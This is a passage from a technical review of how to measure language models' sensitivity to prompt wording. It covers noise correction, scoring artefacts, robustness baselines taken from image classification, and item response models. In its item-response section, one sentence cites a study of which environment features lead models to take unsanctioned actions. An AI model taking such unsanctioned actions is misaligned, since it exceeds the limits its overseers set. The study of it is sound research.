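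Brittleness is the same in both cases, but a developer would respond to them differently. In the original example, choosing any of variants 1 to 5 raises accuracy 10 points above the average. When gains and losses cancel, no choice of variant raises accuracy, and the developer would have to improve the model or combine its answers to several prompts.

*Measured or Real?* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to 15 models and 32 prompt configurations, which vary the wording, the order of the options and the number of solved examples. Results from a single configuration were an unreliable measure of which items are hard for a model, with a reliability of at most 0.65 out of 1. Averaging over all 32 configurations gave reliable values for any model whose results depended on the item at all. The configurations also affected models differently. For the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B, the number of solved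 examples explained 73% of the variance in accuracy between configurations, so a score that combines all the settings would be a poor measure of its sensitivity to wording.

The prompt set also limits which scores can be compared. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that harsher prompt changes would automatically raise the prompt's share of variance, so their scores are comparable only between models tested on the same changes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a stricter definition of a prompt variant, in which only the instructions around the benchmark question may change, while the task, question text, answer format and scoring stay the same. Under that definition, typing errors in the question would not count as prompt variation.

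The same paper splits the variance more finely, into parts for items, prompt variants, repeated runs and the interactions between them. Romanou and colleagues ran each variant once, so their figure for the prompt's share includes any variation between runs.

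## Separating rewording from random sampling and scoring errors

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so their answers can change between runs of the same prompt. A study that runs each prompt variant only once, as *Brittlebench* did, counts these changes as sensitivity to wording. Scoring errors can also inflate the sensitivity score, because a new wording may change an answer's format so that the scoring program no longer recognises it.

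### How much results vary without any rewording

Suppose the average within-item variance from random sampling is 0.15 and the answers are independent. Accuracy on N items then varies between runs with a standard deviation of √(0.15/N), which is 7.1 percentage points on the 30 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, and 0.33 points on MMLU's 14,042 questions. The best and worst of 12 runs differ on average by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 23 points on AIME and 1.1 points on MMLU. Testing 12 rewordings would therefore produce gaps this large on average even if rewording had no effect.

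Standard deviations measured from repeated runs are similar to those the formula gives. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) evaluated three fixed models on 30 AIME problems with three random seeds each, averaging 32 answers per problem. The scores had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points, and the formula gives 7.1/√32, or about 1.25 points.

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, collected 50 answers to every question from four models without changing the prompts. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy differed between its best and worst single runs by 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro (12,187 questions) and by 8.3 points on MuSR (756 reasoning problems). For this model, a 5-point spread across prompt variants would be good evidence of a wording effect on MMLU-Pro but no evidence of one on MuSR.

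Measuring the noise is safer than relying on the formula, because the answers in a run aren't always independent. Llama 3.1 8B's best and worst runs differed by 10.0 points on MMLU-Pro and 18.6 points on GSM8K. The standard errors that Zhang and colleagues report imply gaps of only about 1 and 3 points. Something such as a technical fault probably affected many answers in the same run.

Chance also inflates PSS, regardless of dataset size. If results on the 20 unstable items in the invented benchmark A were coin flips under every variant, PSS would still average 0.10, compared with 0.111 when wording determines every result.

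### Running each prompt more than once

We can remove the noise from PSS by running every variant at least twice on each item. The ordinary PSS is the rate at which results from different variants disagree. To get the corrected score, we subtract the rate at which two runs of the same variant disagree, since that disagreement can't be due to wording.

To see what this leaves, suppose the model succeeds on an item with probability a under one variant and b under another. Results from the two variants disagree with probability a(1−b) + b(1−a). Repeated runs disagree with probability 2a(1−a) under the first variant and 2b(1−b) under the second. Subtracting the average of these two from the disagreement between variants gives

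a(1−b) + b(1−a) − a(1−a) − b(1−b) = (a−b)².

The corrected PSS is therefore the average squared difference between the success probabilities of two variants. It is zero if wording doesn't affect the probability of success, however random the answers are.

| Behaviour of A's 20 unstable items | Disagreement between variants | Disagreement between runs of one variant | Corrected PSS |
|---|---|---|---|
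| Always right under variants 1–5, always wrong under 6–10 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Right 70% of the time under variants 1–5, 30% under 6–10 | 0.102 | 0.084 | 0.018 |
| Right 50% of the time under every variant | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |

The raw scores are almost the same in all three cases, although wording explains everything in the first and nothing in the last.

The same approach works with variances. If we average K runs of each variant, the variance between the averages still includes 1/K of the variance of a single run, so we subtract that amount. Wang makes this correction when estimating how much the difference between two models varies from question to question. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, omitting the correction with K = 5 produced an error of about 70%, even when resampling increased the number of questions to 2,000. Adding questions doesn't remove the bias because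 it is present on every question.

Wang also shows that the noise is best estimated by measuring the variance on each question and averaging the results. A simpler method is to run the whole benchmark several times and take the variance of the total scores. In a simulation with 100 coin-flip questions and five runs, the variance of this simpler estimate was about 500 times as large, because it used only five total scores instead of measuring the noise on 100 separate questions.

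Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* uses a statistical model to estimate all the sources of variation jointly. The MMLU experiment ran every combination of 200 questions, four prompt variants, three models and three temperatures eight times, producing 57,600 answers. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompt variants, and the prompt terms accounted for 2.7% of the variance.

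*Brittlebench* estimates that the prompt accounts for over half of the variance in single results on MMLU. Messing's figure refers to the variance of the average score, where prompt effects that help some questions and harm others mostly cancel.

### Reporting a ratio with a no-effect value

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, report a ratio instead of subtracting the noise. They collected 12 answers to each question, divided equally among two, three, four or six paraphrases. To calculate variances for open-ended answers, they turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Their prompt sensitivity ratio is the variance between the paraphrases' average answers divided by the total variance.

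This ratio is above zero even when paraphrasing has no effect, because the average answers for different paraphrases differ by chance. An average of n random answers has 1/n of the variance of a single answer, so Cox and colleagues use 1/n as the no-effect value and interpret anything higher as prompt sensitivity.

They compared the base Llama 2 7B model with a chat version that had extra training, on 1,000 questions from each of two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions (NQ).

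| Paraphrases × answers to each | No-effect value | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | NQ, base | NQ, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 16.7% | 34.0% | 38.0% | 25.5% | 32.1% |
| 3 × 4 | 25.0% | 38.0% | 40.7% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 4 × 3 | 33.3% | 44.2% | 46.3% | 40.3% | 43.9% |
| 6 × 2 | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.5% | 53.4% | 54.6% |

All the ratios are above the no-effect value of 1/n, and the chat model's are always higher than the base model's. Cox and colleagues conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to prompts. But subtracting 1/n doesn't make different designs comparable. On TriviaQA, the base model's ratio exceeds 1/n by 17 points in the first row but by only 3 in the last.

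Part of the problem may be how the ratio treats questions whose answers never vary. To avoid dividing zero by zero, Cox and colleagues add a small constant to the numerator and twice that constant to the denominator. A question with no variation at all therefore gets a ratio of 50%. If the published figures are averages over questions, as seems likely, these perfectly stable questions make a model look more sensitive in every row except the last, where 50% is also the no-effect value. In that row, the chat model exceeds the base model by only 0.7 points on TriviaQA and 1.2 on NQ, compared with 4.0 and 6.6 in the first row. (With only two answers per paraphrase, a real wording effect would also raise the ratio less.)

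The value 1/n is an approximation. If the variances are plain averages of squared deviations, the expected ratio with two paraphrases and six answers to each is about 9%, not the 16.7% that 1/n gives. Randomly reassigning each question's 12 answers to its paraphrases and recalculating the ratio would give a safer baseline and would also account for questions with no variation.

### System prompts on IFBench and AIME

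A ratio can also be high because noise is small rather than because wording has a large effect. Partly for this reason, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose subtraction in *p1*. They found a ratio of prompt variance to noise unstable, and it would have favoured very easy and very hard questions, where noise is small.

They study prompt optimisation, an automated search for a better system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a user's question). They had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, write 16 system prompts and answer each question 128 times under each prompt. The questions were the 30 from AIME 2024 and 64 from the training set of IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output. If the model's success rate on a question under one system prompt is p, the noise variance in the rate measured from 128 answers is p(1−p)/128. They estimated this noise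 variance and subtracted it from the variance between the 16 measured rates.

The variance across system prompts was substantially larger than the variance across responses on IFBench, but smaller on AIME. Prompt optimisation was correspondingly more effective on IFBench, where training on all the questions raised the model's accuracy from 35.0% to 39.5%. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 problems stayed at about 47%.

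However, the system prompt can still matter a great deal on AIME. When Gao and colleagues trained on just two AIME questions, chosen because their combined results varied most between system prompts, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose to 54.0%. Different questions favoured different system prompts, so much of the effect cancelled out in the average over all 30. (The winning system prompt told the model to write out its unedited thoughts, including dead ends, so this is a bigger change than a rewording.)

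Because of this cancelling, the score for a whole dataset can depend on the number of questions even after we remove the noise. On both datasets, the variance across system prompts fell as Gao and colleagues included more questions. A benchmark with 30 questions will therefore tend to have a larger corrected spread than one with 3,000, even if the individual questions are equally sensitive. Correcting the variance for each question and then averaging avoids this problem.

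On IFBench, the ratio of prompt variance to noise stayed constant as the number of questions grew. We would expect this if the prompts' effects on different questions were unrelated. Gao and colleagues see this as a sign that the same system prompts help many of IFBench's questions, but then the ratio should have risen, because adding questions would shrink the noise without shrinking a shared benefit.

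### How much of the sensitivity comes from marking

Repeated runs can't reveal that a scoring program fails to recognise a particular answer format, because the program will make the same mistake every time. We can test for this by scoring the same answers another way.

Hua and colleagues compared conventional scoring with an alternative across seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional method was likelihood scoring, which takes the option the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. In the alternative, the model wrote an answer and a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared it with the correct one.

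This comparison is the source of the fall in Gemma-2's standard deviation on ARC-Challenge from 0.28 to 0.005, mentioned in the first section. Under likelihood scoring, accuracy ranged from 90% with the best template to 25% with the worst. Since 25% is the chance level with four options, the worst template's score gives almost no information about the model's knowledge.

A judge model isn't always necessary. On MATH, the conventional scoring program simplifies algebra and recognises equivalent expressions. Switching to the judge barely changed the average correlation between model rankings under different templates, which was 0.959 with the program and 0.965 with the judge.

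The ranking results vary more on the multiple-choice benchmarks. For the four open models, using the judge raised the average correlation from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues also report 0.90 for GPQA Diamond, but that figure includes three proprietary models that have no likelihood scores, and adding models of clearly different ability makes a ranking look more stable.

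Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported prompt sensitivity is an artefact of evaluation. The ARC-Challenge result strongly supports this for likelihood scoring, but it doesn't isolate marking errors, because the way the model answers also changes between the two conditions. Answers chosen by comparing the probabilities of fixed options may vary more with prompt wording than written answers do, even if both are marked perfectly.

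A standard deviation of 0.005 is also consistent with individual answers changing between templates. In the human-checked sample, 14% of ARC-Challenge questions had mixed results across templates. If changes occurred at about that rate and were independent across questions, they would produce a standard deviation of about 0.004 on the full test set of 1,172 questions. The judge's result therefore suggests that no template was much better or worse overall, but templates may still have affected particular questions.

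Judges also add some variation. Hua and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on ARC-Challenge and found a standard deviation of 0.005 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.020 when Gemini judged its own answers. For the other six models, the choice of judge made little difference.

The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect its verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two judge models to choose the better of two responses, using two judging prompts with the same meaning and 20 trials of each. The majority verdict was the same under both prompts on eight of ten questions for GPT-4o-mini and seven of ten for GPT-4.1-mini. Ten questions is a small sample, and choosing the better response is harder than checking an answer against a known solution.

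### When the format is part of the task

A lenient judge may hide failures that matter to users. Suppose the model answers the 20 unstable items of benchmark A correctly under all ten variants, but under variants 6 to 10 it writes a sentence instead of the single letter requested. Scoring with a strict program would give a spread of 20 points, while scoring with a lenient judge would give zero. The judge's result is the relevant one for a person reading the answers, but if a company's software expects a letter, a fifth of its requests fail under half the prompts.

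It also matters whether the prompt asked for the format. Messing wrote a fifth MMLU variant that omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses were so long that they were cut off. Messing excluded this variant because it changed the required answer format. Marking the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. Those responses would have been real failures if the prompt had asked for a letter, but this one didn't.

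Evaluators can mark the same written answers both strictly and leniently and publish a sensitivity score for each. The difference between the scores shows how much of the sensitivity comes from answer format. Readers can't tell this from a single score, and the scores of two benchmarks with different marking rules may differ only because one marks answers more strictly.

### Costs and limits of the correction

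*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) recommends running an evaluation about ten times or more on fixed inputs to measure how much the results vary. Ten runs of 12 prompt variants on all of MMLU would take almost 1.7 million answers. But two runs per variant are enough for an unbiased estimate of the noise, and evaluators can repeat runs on a sample of the items.

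Repeating the same prompt is also a poor way to make the average score more accurate. In Messing's MMLU tests, running one prompt three times on each question produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a design with the same budget that added questions first and then prompt variants. It therefore makes sense to use repeats in a small pilot study to measure the noise, and use the rest of the budget for more questions and prompts.

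Subtraction can make the estimate negative, even though the squared difference it estimates can't be. If A's unstable items were coin flips and we ran ten variants twice each, the corrected PSS would average zero with a standard error of about 0.007, so about half of such studies would get a negative value. The modest wording effect in the middle row of the earlier table, 0.018, would be only about two and a half standard errors above zero. Replacing negative values with zero makes the average over many models or datasets too high.

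Many studies, including Hua and colleagues', use greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token, to avoid noise. This can make a very small effect look large. Suppose there are two possible one-token answers, and the right one has a probability of 51% under one prompt and 49% under another. Greedy decoding gives the right answer under the first prompt and the wrong one under the second, so the item's PSS is 1, while the squared difference in probability is 0.0004. Greedy decoding can also hide a large effect, such as a fall from 90% to 60%, because the most probable answer stays the same.

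Noise estimates from random sampling can't simply be subtracted from greedy results, because sampling and greedy decoding measure different things. Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% on MuSR with greedy decoding but averaged 29.0% over Zhang and colleagues' 50 sampled runs. Temperature also affects how much noise needs removing. When Wang compared models on CRUXEval, a code benchmark, most of the variance came from differences between repeated answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.8, but from differences between questions at 0.2. The total variance stayed about the same.

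Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee identical answers either. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which repeated requests gave different outputs under greedy decoding or on hosted services that should have been deterministic. Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which differences in computing infrastructure caused accuracy to vary with a standard deviation of up to nine points at a temperature of zero. Evaluators who use greedy decoding should still repeat some runs.

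Accuracy still limits how high the score can go after noise is removed, because on average the correction never raises the score. Benchmarks A and B have no noise in their original form, so both keep a PSS of 0.111 and the disagreement between PDR and kappa remains.

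## Comparing a model with other models on the same altered data

PDR and kappa give conflicting results for benchmarks A and B because they are based on different assumptions about how much an equally robust model would lose at different levels of accuracy. We can avoid these assumptions by running other models on the same clean and altered prompts and measuring how much they lose. If most models lose 30 points on B, a loss of 20 points is fairly good.

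Researchers in image classification developed two methods for this comparison, in 2019 and 2020. Some recent studies of language models, such as *Brittlebench*, have the data these methods need but compare raw performance losses. *LANTERN* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were more robust and consistently more accurate than base models. A raw loss can't show whether an instruction-tuned model is unusually robust or only as robust as other models of similar accuracy.

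### Dividing a model's errors by AlexNet's

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark made by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, to photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 categories. Each corruption has five levels of severity.

Some corruptions are much harder than others. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012:

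corruption error = model's average error over the five severities / AlexNet's average error over the same images.

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100. A model that makes few errors on clean images will usually have a low mCE even if corruption harms it badly. The relative version therefore subtracts each model's clean error first:

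relative corruption error = (model's error on corrupted images − its clean error) / (AlexNet's error on corrupted images − its clean error).

ResNet-50, a later network, has a clean error of 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. The ResNet-50 errors below are calculated from the published ratios and AlexNet's published errors.

| Corruption | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's error | Corruption error | Rise for AlexNet | Rise for ResNet-50 | Relative corruption error |
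|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 71% | 80 | 45 points | 47 points | 104 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32% | 57 | 13 points | 8 points | 62 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 47% | 77 | 17 points | 23 points | 132 |
| Average of all 15 | 79% | 61% | 76.7 | 35 points | 37 points | 105.0 |

ResNet-50 is clearly better than AlexNet by mCE but slightly worse by the relative version, because its accuracy drops slightly more under corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness barely changed between the two networks and that higher accuracy explains most of the improvement in mCE.

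The relative version still counts percentage points. It treats a rise in errors from 24% to 61% as slightly worse than a rise from 44% to 79%, which is a judgement about how to compare losses at different starting accuracies. Using AlexNet as the baseline puts the corruptions on one scale, but it doesn't establish how much a robust model with ResNet-50's clean accuracy should lose.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also proposed a measure closer to prompt sensitivity, which counts how often a model's prediction changes across a sequence of slightly altered images, whether or not it is right. The flip rate is this frequency divided by AlexNet's. ResNet-50's mean flip rate is 58, so it looks much steadier than AlexNet, although its relative mCE is a little worse. They found no natural way to define a relative version of the flip rate, so it isn't adjusted for accuracy. As with output consistency, a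 more accurate model may change its prediction less often simply because right answers match each other.

### Old and unusual reference models

The choice of baseline determines how much each corruption counts, though Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that gets everything wrong. Any baseline does give every model the same scale. But AlexNet's error is 92.3% on impulse noise and 56.5% on brightness, so one point of error on brightness adds 1.6 times as much to mCE as one point on impulse noise. In the relative version it adds almost four times as much, because brightness raised AlexNet's error by only 13 points and impulse noise raised it by 49.

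These weights reflect what was hard for AlexNet, a network from 2012. If a new model has trouble with a corruption that AlexNet handled well, the ratio can become very large. SqueezeNet, a small network with about the same clean accuracy as AlexNet, has a corruption error of 134 on JPEG images but a relative corruption error of 229. Its relative mCE is 117.9, and would be about 110 without the JPEG corruption.

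The model loses 20 points on both invented benchmarks, A and B, so any difference between its relative errors on them comes from the reference model's losses. If the reference loses 10 points on A and 40 on B, the model's relative error is 2.0 on A and 0.5 on B. If the reference instead loses 40 points on A and 10 on B, the two scores are reversed.

An old language model would be a particularly bad reference on a hard dataset. If it guesses on every four-option question, its accuracy is about 25% under both clean and altered prompts. Its drop in accuracy is then close to zero, and dividing by that drop gives a huge or meaningless score. A newer reference avoids this problem for a while, but scores computed with it aren't comparable with the old ones.

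Using the same reference model doesn't guarantee the same reference values either. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers had prepared ImageNet-C in slightly different ways, and specifies whose AlexNet figures it used. It also reports the plain average error, which doesn't depend on AlexNet. For language models, the reference values would depend on the exact prompts, scoring rule and model version, so a study would need to publish all of these.

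### Measuring the distance from a line

The second method replaces the single reference model with a trend across many models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) begins with two hypothetical models. One has 80% accuracy on the original test set and 75% on a changed one. The other has 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the changed data, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with only 5 for the first.

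To adjust for accuracy, they ask how a model compares with others that are equally accurate on the original data. They evaluated 204 image classifiers and fitted a line to the 78 standard ones, which had been trained only on ImageNet and without any special technique for robustness. The line predicts accuracy on the changed data from accuracy on the original data. Effective robustness is the difference between the two figures:

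effective robustness = observed accuracy on the changed data − predicted accuracy.

On ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers built by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, the line explained nearly all the variation among standard models, with an r² of 1.00 after rounding. The r² was 0.83 for one of the video datasets, whose categories matched ImageNet's less well. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) cites similar trends for other kinds of data, including SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. It also cites a theoretical explanation, which is that a line should appear if models tend to get the same examples right and wrong.

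Adjusting for accuracy can greatly weaken an apparent correlation. An earlier study reported a correlation of about 0.95 between robustness on video frames and accuracy on images with altered colours. Better models do well on both tests, which is enough to produce a correlation. After adjusting for original accuracy, Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5, though the two studies also prepared their data differently. One model in the Taori study, trained on images with altered colour saturation, lost 1% of accuracy when saturation changed, while an ordinary model lost 12%. On video, the same two models lost 18% and 19%.

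A technique can raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy everywhere, so a high score doesn't make a model a good choice. On one set of videos, Taori and colleagues scored each model by its worst result among nearly identical frames, as one might take the worst of several prompt variants. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but were less accurate on the worst frames than comparable models without that training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the altered data when a technique is added to a model.

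### Why the line uses logits

Taori and colleagues convert every accuracy to a logit, ln(p/(1−p)), before fitting the line. This is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. An accuracy of 50% has a logit of 0, 95% has a logit of 2.94, and 5% has a logit of −2.94. If x is the original accuracy, the line is

logit(predicted accuracy) = w × logit(x) + b,

where w and b come from the fit. Converting the result back from a logit gives the predicted accuracy.

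They chose logits mainly because straight lines fitted best on that scale. The logit scale also gives more weight to improvements near 100%, where each additional point is harder to gain. It also keeps predictions between 0% and 100%, while a straight line fitted to raw accuracies can go outside that range.

The slope w has a simple meaning when it equals 1: the altered data multiply every model's odds of success by the same factor. Suppose the odds fall to a third. A model with 95% clean accuracy has odds of 19 to 1, which become 6.3 to 1, or 86%. A model with 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1, which become 0.5 to 1, or 33%. The first loses 9 points and the second loses 27, though the line treats the damage as equal. (Item response models use the same transform for single items.)

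Measured in logits, without comparison to other models, the loss is much larger on A than on B. The fall from 95% to 75% on A is 1.85 logits, and the fall from 60% to 40% on B is 0.81. Effective robustness doesn't assume that equal falls in logits are equally bad, because the slope and position of the line come from data.

### The score on A and B

Suppose we fit a separate line for each benchmark, and the lines predict accuracies of 0.80 on A and 0.30 on B under the altered prompt.

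| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Predicted accuracy under the altered prompt | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Observed accuracy under the altered prompt | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Effective robustness | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Effective robustness if the model had lost nothing | +0.15 | +0.30 |
| Observed loss divided by predicted loss | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The model is less robust than expected on A and more robust than expected on B. It lost 20 points on each, but a typical model of the same clean accuracy would lose 15 points on A and 30 on B.

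The sizes of the two scores are harder to compare than their signs. The line is fitted in logits, but the final subtraction uses ordinary accuracies, so the limits of the accuracy scale apply again. A model that lost nothing would score 0.15 on A and 0.30 on B. Averaging scores over several benchmarks would therefore give more credit for robustness where typical losses are large.

Dividing the observed loss by the predicted loss avoids this problem. This ratio is the relative corruption error with a typical model of equal clean accuracy in place of AlexNet. On any benchmark, it is 0 for a model that loses nothing and 1 for a typical model, but it becomes unstable where typical models lose very little.

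### Which models define normal

The predictions depend on which models we use to fit the line. Taori and colleagues had a natural group of standard models because so many had the same training data. Language models have no obvious equivalent, because developers train them on different and often secret data, and many may already train on reworded prompts. If next year's standard models are steadier and the prediction on A rises from 0.80 to 0.85, the same model's score falls from −0.05 to −0.10, though its answers haven't changed.

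In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) left CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million image-text pairs, out of the standard group used to fit the line because it was unclear which test sets resembled its training data. They compared it with the line as a special case. This is reasonable, but including CLIP could have moved the line towards it and made it look more ordinary.

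Effective robustness also depends on the stage of training. Andreassen and colleagues tracked models pretrained on large datasets as they were fine-tuned on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, these models rose above the line midway through fine-tuning and returned to it by the end. Later in fine-tuning, effective robustness fell while accuracy was still improving on both the original and the changed images, so a developer who chose the version with the highest effective robustness would have chosen a less accurate model.

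### Which test set counts as the original

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that changing the original test set can reverse which models appear more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the changed data. The YFCC models appeared more robust when they measured original accuracy on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models mostly appeared more robust when they measured it on images from YFCC.

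Each group looked robust when the original test set didn't match its training data. The mismatch lowered its original accuracy, which lowered the prediction it had to beat. Shi and colleagues therefore fit a plane to the results on both test sets:

logit(predicted accuracy) = w₁ × logit(accuracy on test set 1) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on test set 2) + b.

With ImageNet as the only original test set, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 averaged +1.7 points for the YFCC models and −1.2 for the ImageNet models. With both original test sets, it averaged −0.2 for each group. The fit improved most when comparing ImageNet models with models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one original test set explained 22% of the variation and two explained 98%.

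In a prompt study, accuracy under the clean prompt takes the place of original accuracy. A model trained on a benchmark's usual format would probably do especially well on the clean prompt, so the line would predict a high score under other formats. The model might then look brittle compared with one that had equally little training on every format. The order of the two models could reverse if we chose a different format as the clean prompt. Fitting the line on several common formats might help for the same reason that using two test sets did.

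The method is hard to apply to commercial models because it requires knowing what every model was trained on, which Shi and colleagues list as a limitation. It also requires many models. Their comparison of ImageNet and YFCC used 103, many of which they trained themselves on parts or mixtures of the two datasets to get a wide range of accuracies.

### Strong models and small samples

A line that fits weak models may not fit strong ones. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (*Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, 2022) compared image models trained on captions with models trained on category labels. Which kind was more robust depended on the training dataset. Changing only how the training images were filtered and labelled could alter robustness by up to 20%. They conclude that researchers can't rely on a logit line to hold at both low and high accuracy unless the models have the same architecture,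 training objective, data and labelling method. They raise the same objection to dividing accuracy on the altered data by accuracy on the original data.

This is a serious problem for the newest language models, which are often more accurate than any model available for the fit, so their predictions come from extending the line past the data. If a new model falls above or below the line, it may be unusually robust or fragile, or the trend may curve beyond the data.

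Taori and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of images chosen because ResNet-50 had misclassified them, against their accuracy on ImageNet, and the trend bent sharply at ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 did little better than guessing on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A, so the two groups needed separate fitted lines. Something similar could happen with prompts selected because they made one language model fail, which is how *PromptRobust* selected its prompts.

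The logit scale also magnifies errors in measuring very high accuracies. On 100 items, the difference between 98 and 99 correct answers is 0.70 logits, while the difference between 50 and 51 is 0.04. A perfect score has no finite logit, so a researcher must exclude it or adjust it by some rule.

With few models, the line is uncertain. Suppose we fit A's line to eight models that scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, and the model we are scoring has a clean logit 1.5 standard deviations above their average. The 95% confidence interval for its predicted accuracy is about 71% to 87%. The observed 75% is well within that range, so we could conclude almost nothing from the score of −0.05. With 78 models, the interval would be about 78% to 82%, which excludes 75%. Even then, one standard deviation of scatter is about 5 points at this accuracy, so many ordinary models would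 fall as far below the line as ours does.

Taori and colleagues show the uncertainty in their fitted line by drawing 1,000 new samples of models, with repeats allowed, and refitting the line to each. Prompt studies should do this routinely, because they often test only eight or ten models, and several of these may be versions of the same model, which makes the effective number smaller. Singh and colleagues had a small standard group of models, so they trained each one on several amounts of data to get more points for the fit. They also checked how well the line fitted each dataset, since earlier studies disagreed on whether Camelyon, a set of medical images, follows a linear trend.

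### Why zero means typical

A score of zero means that a model does as well on the altered data as other models of the same clean accuracy. All of the standard models in Taori and colleagues' study were less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original images, so a score of zero there still meant a loss of accuracy. The most accurate model they tested had an effective robustness of 1.1 points, but it still lost 7.5 points of accuracy, compared with the 8.6 that the line predicted.

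Effective robustness only compares a model with its peers on each benchmark, so it can't show that models in general are more brittle on A than on B. The models used for the fit will average close to zero on any dataset, whether the altered prompts are harmless or disastrous. For example, if a rewording cut every language model's odds of success to a tenth, a model with 80% clean accuracy would fall to 29%, yet every model would be on the fitted line and score zero.

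The fitted lines contain some of the missing information. Taori and colleagues used changed test sets that people had checked carefully, so an ideal classifier should have had about the same accuracy on the original and changed sets. If altered prompts have been checked in the same way, the gap between the fitted line and the line of equal accuracy measures how much rewording harms a typical model. Comparing the fitted lines for two benchmarks at the same clean accuracy also comes closer to removing the effect of difficulty.

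This changes the result for A and B. The typical loss was 15 points from a clean accuracy of 95% on A, and 30 points from 60% on B. If both lines have a slope of 1, the altered prompt divides the odds of success by 4.75 on A and by 3.5 on B. A typical model with 80% clean accuracy would then fall to 46% on A and 53% on B, so the altered prompt lowers accuracy slightly more on A.

This comparison needs enough models that score around 80% on each benchmark; otherwise, one of the lines is an extrapolation. The two groups will also consist mostly of different models, since a model that scores 80% on an easy benchmark is weaker than one that scores 80% on a hard benchmark. If stronger models are steadier for reasons unrelated to the dataset, the hard benchmark will look less sensitive than it is.

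## Estimating prompt effects with item response models

The lines fitted in the previous section use the logit of a whole dataset's accuracy. Item response theory applies the logit scale to single items. Psychologists developed it for exams, where a pupil who scores 70% on an easy test may know less than one who scores 60% on a hard test. The simplest version, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives every test-taker an ability and every item a difficulty, and predicts each result from the difference between them.

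To study rewording, we can treat the prompt variants of one language model as the test-takers. If θ is a variant's effect and β is an item's difficulty, then

logit(probability of success) = θ − β.

On one item, the logits of two variants differ by (θ₁ − β) − (θ₂ − β) = θ₁ − θ₂. The difficulty β cancels, so easy and hard items should give the same estimate of how much better one variant is than another. The standard deviation of θ across variants would be a natural sensitivity score.

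The same shift in logits still produces different changes in percentage points. Raising θ by 0.5 moves an item from 50% to 62%, but it moves an item at 95% only to 97%. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of which features of an environment lead models to take unsanctioned actions, uses the logit scale for this reason. It treats rises from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% as about equal, because each roughly doubles the odds. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), which tests how option labels and separators affect questions about images, instead fits its model to raw accuracy, so a one-point change counts the same at any starting accuracy.

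The figures of 62% and 97% apply to a single item, or to a dataset whose items are all equally hard. Suppose half the items have a logit of 3 and half have a logit of −3. Mean accuracy is 50%, but adding 0.5 to every item's logit raises it only to 52.3%, because no item starts near 50% accuracy, where a shift has the largest effect. The change in the logit of overall accuracy therefore understates the effect on the items, especially when difficulty varies widely.

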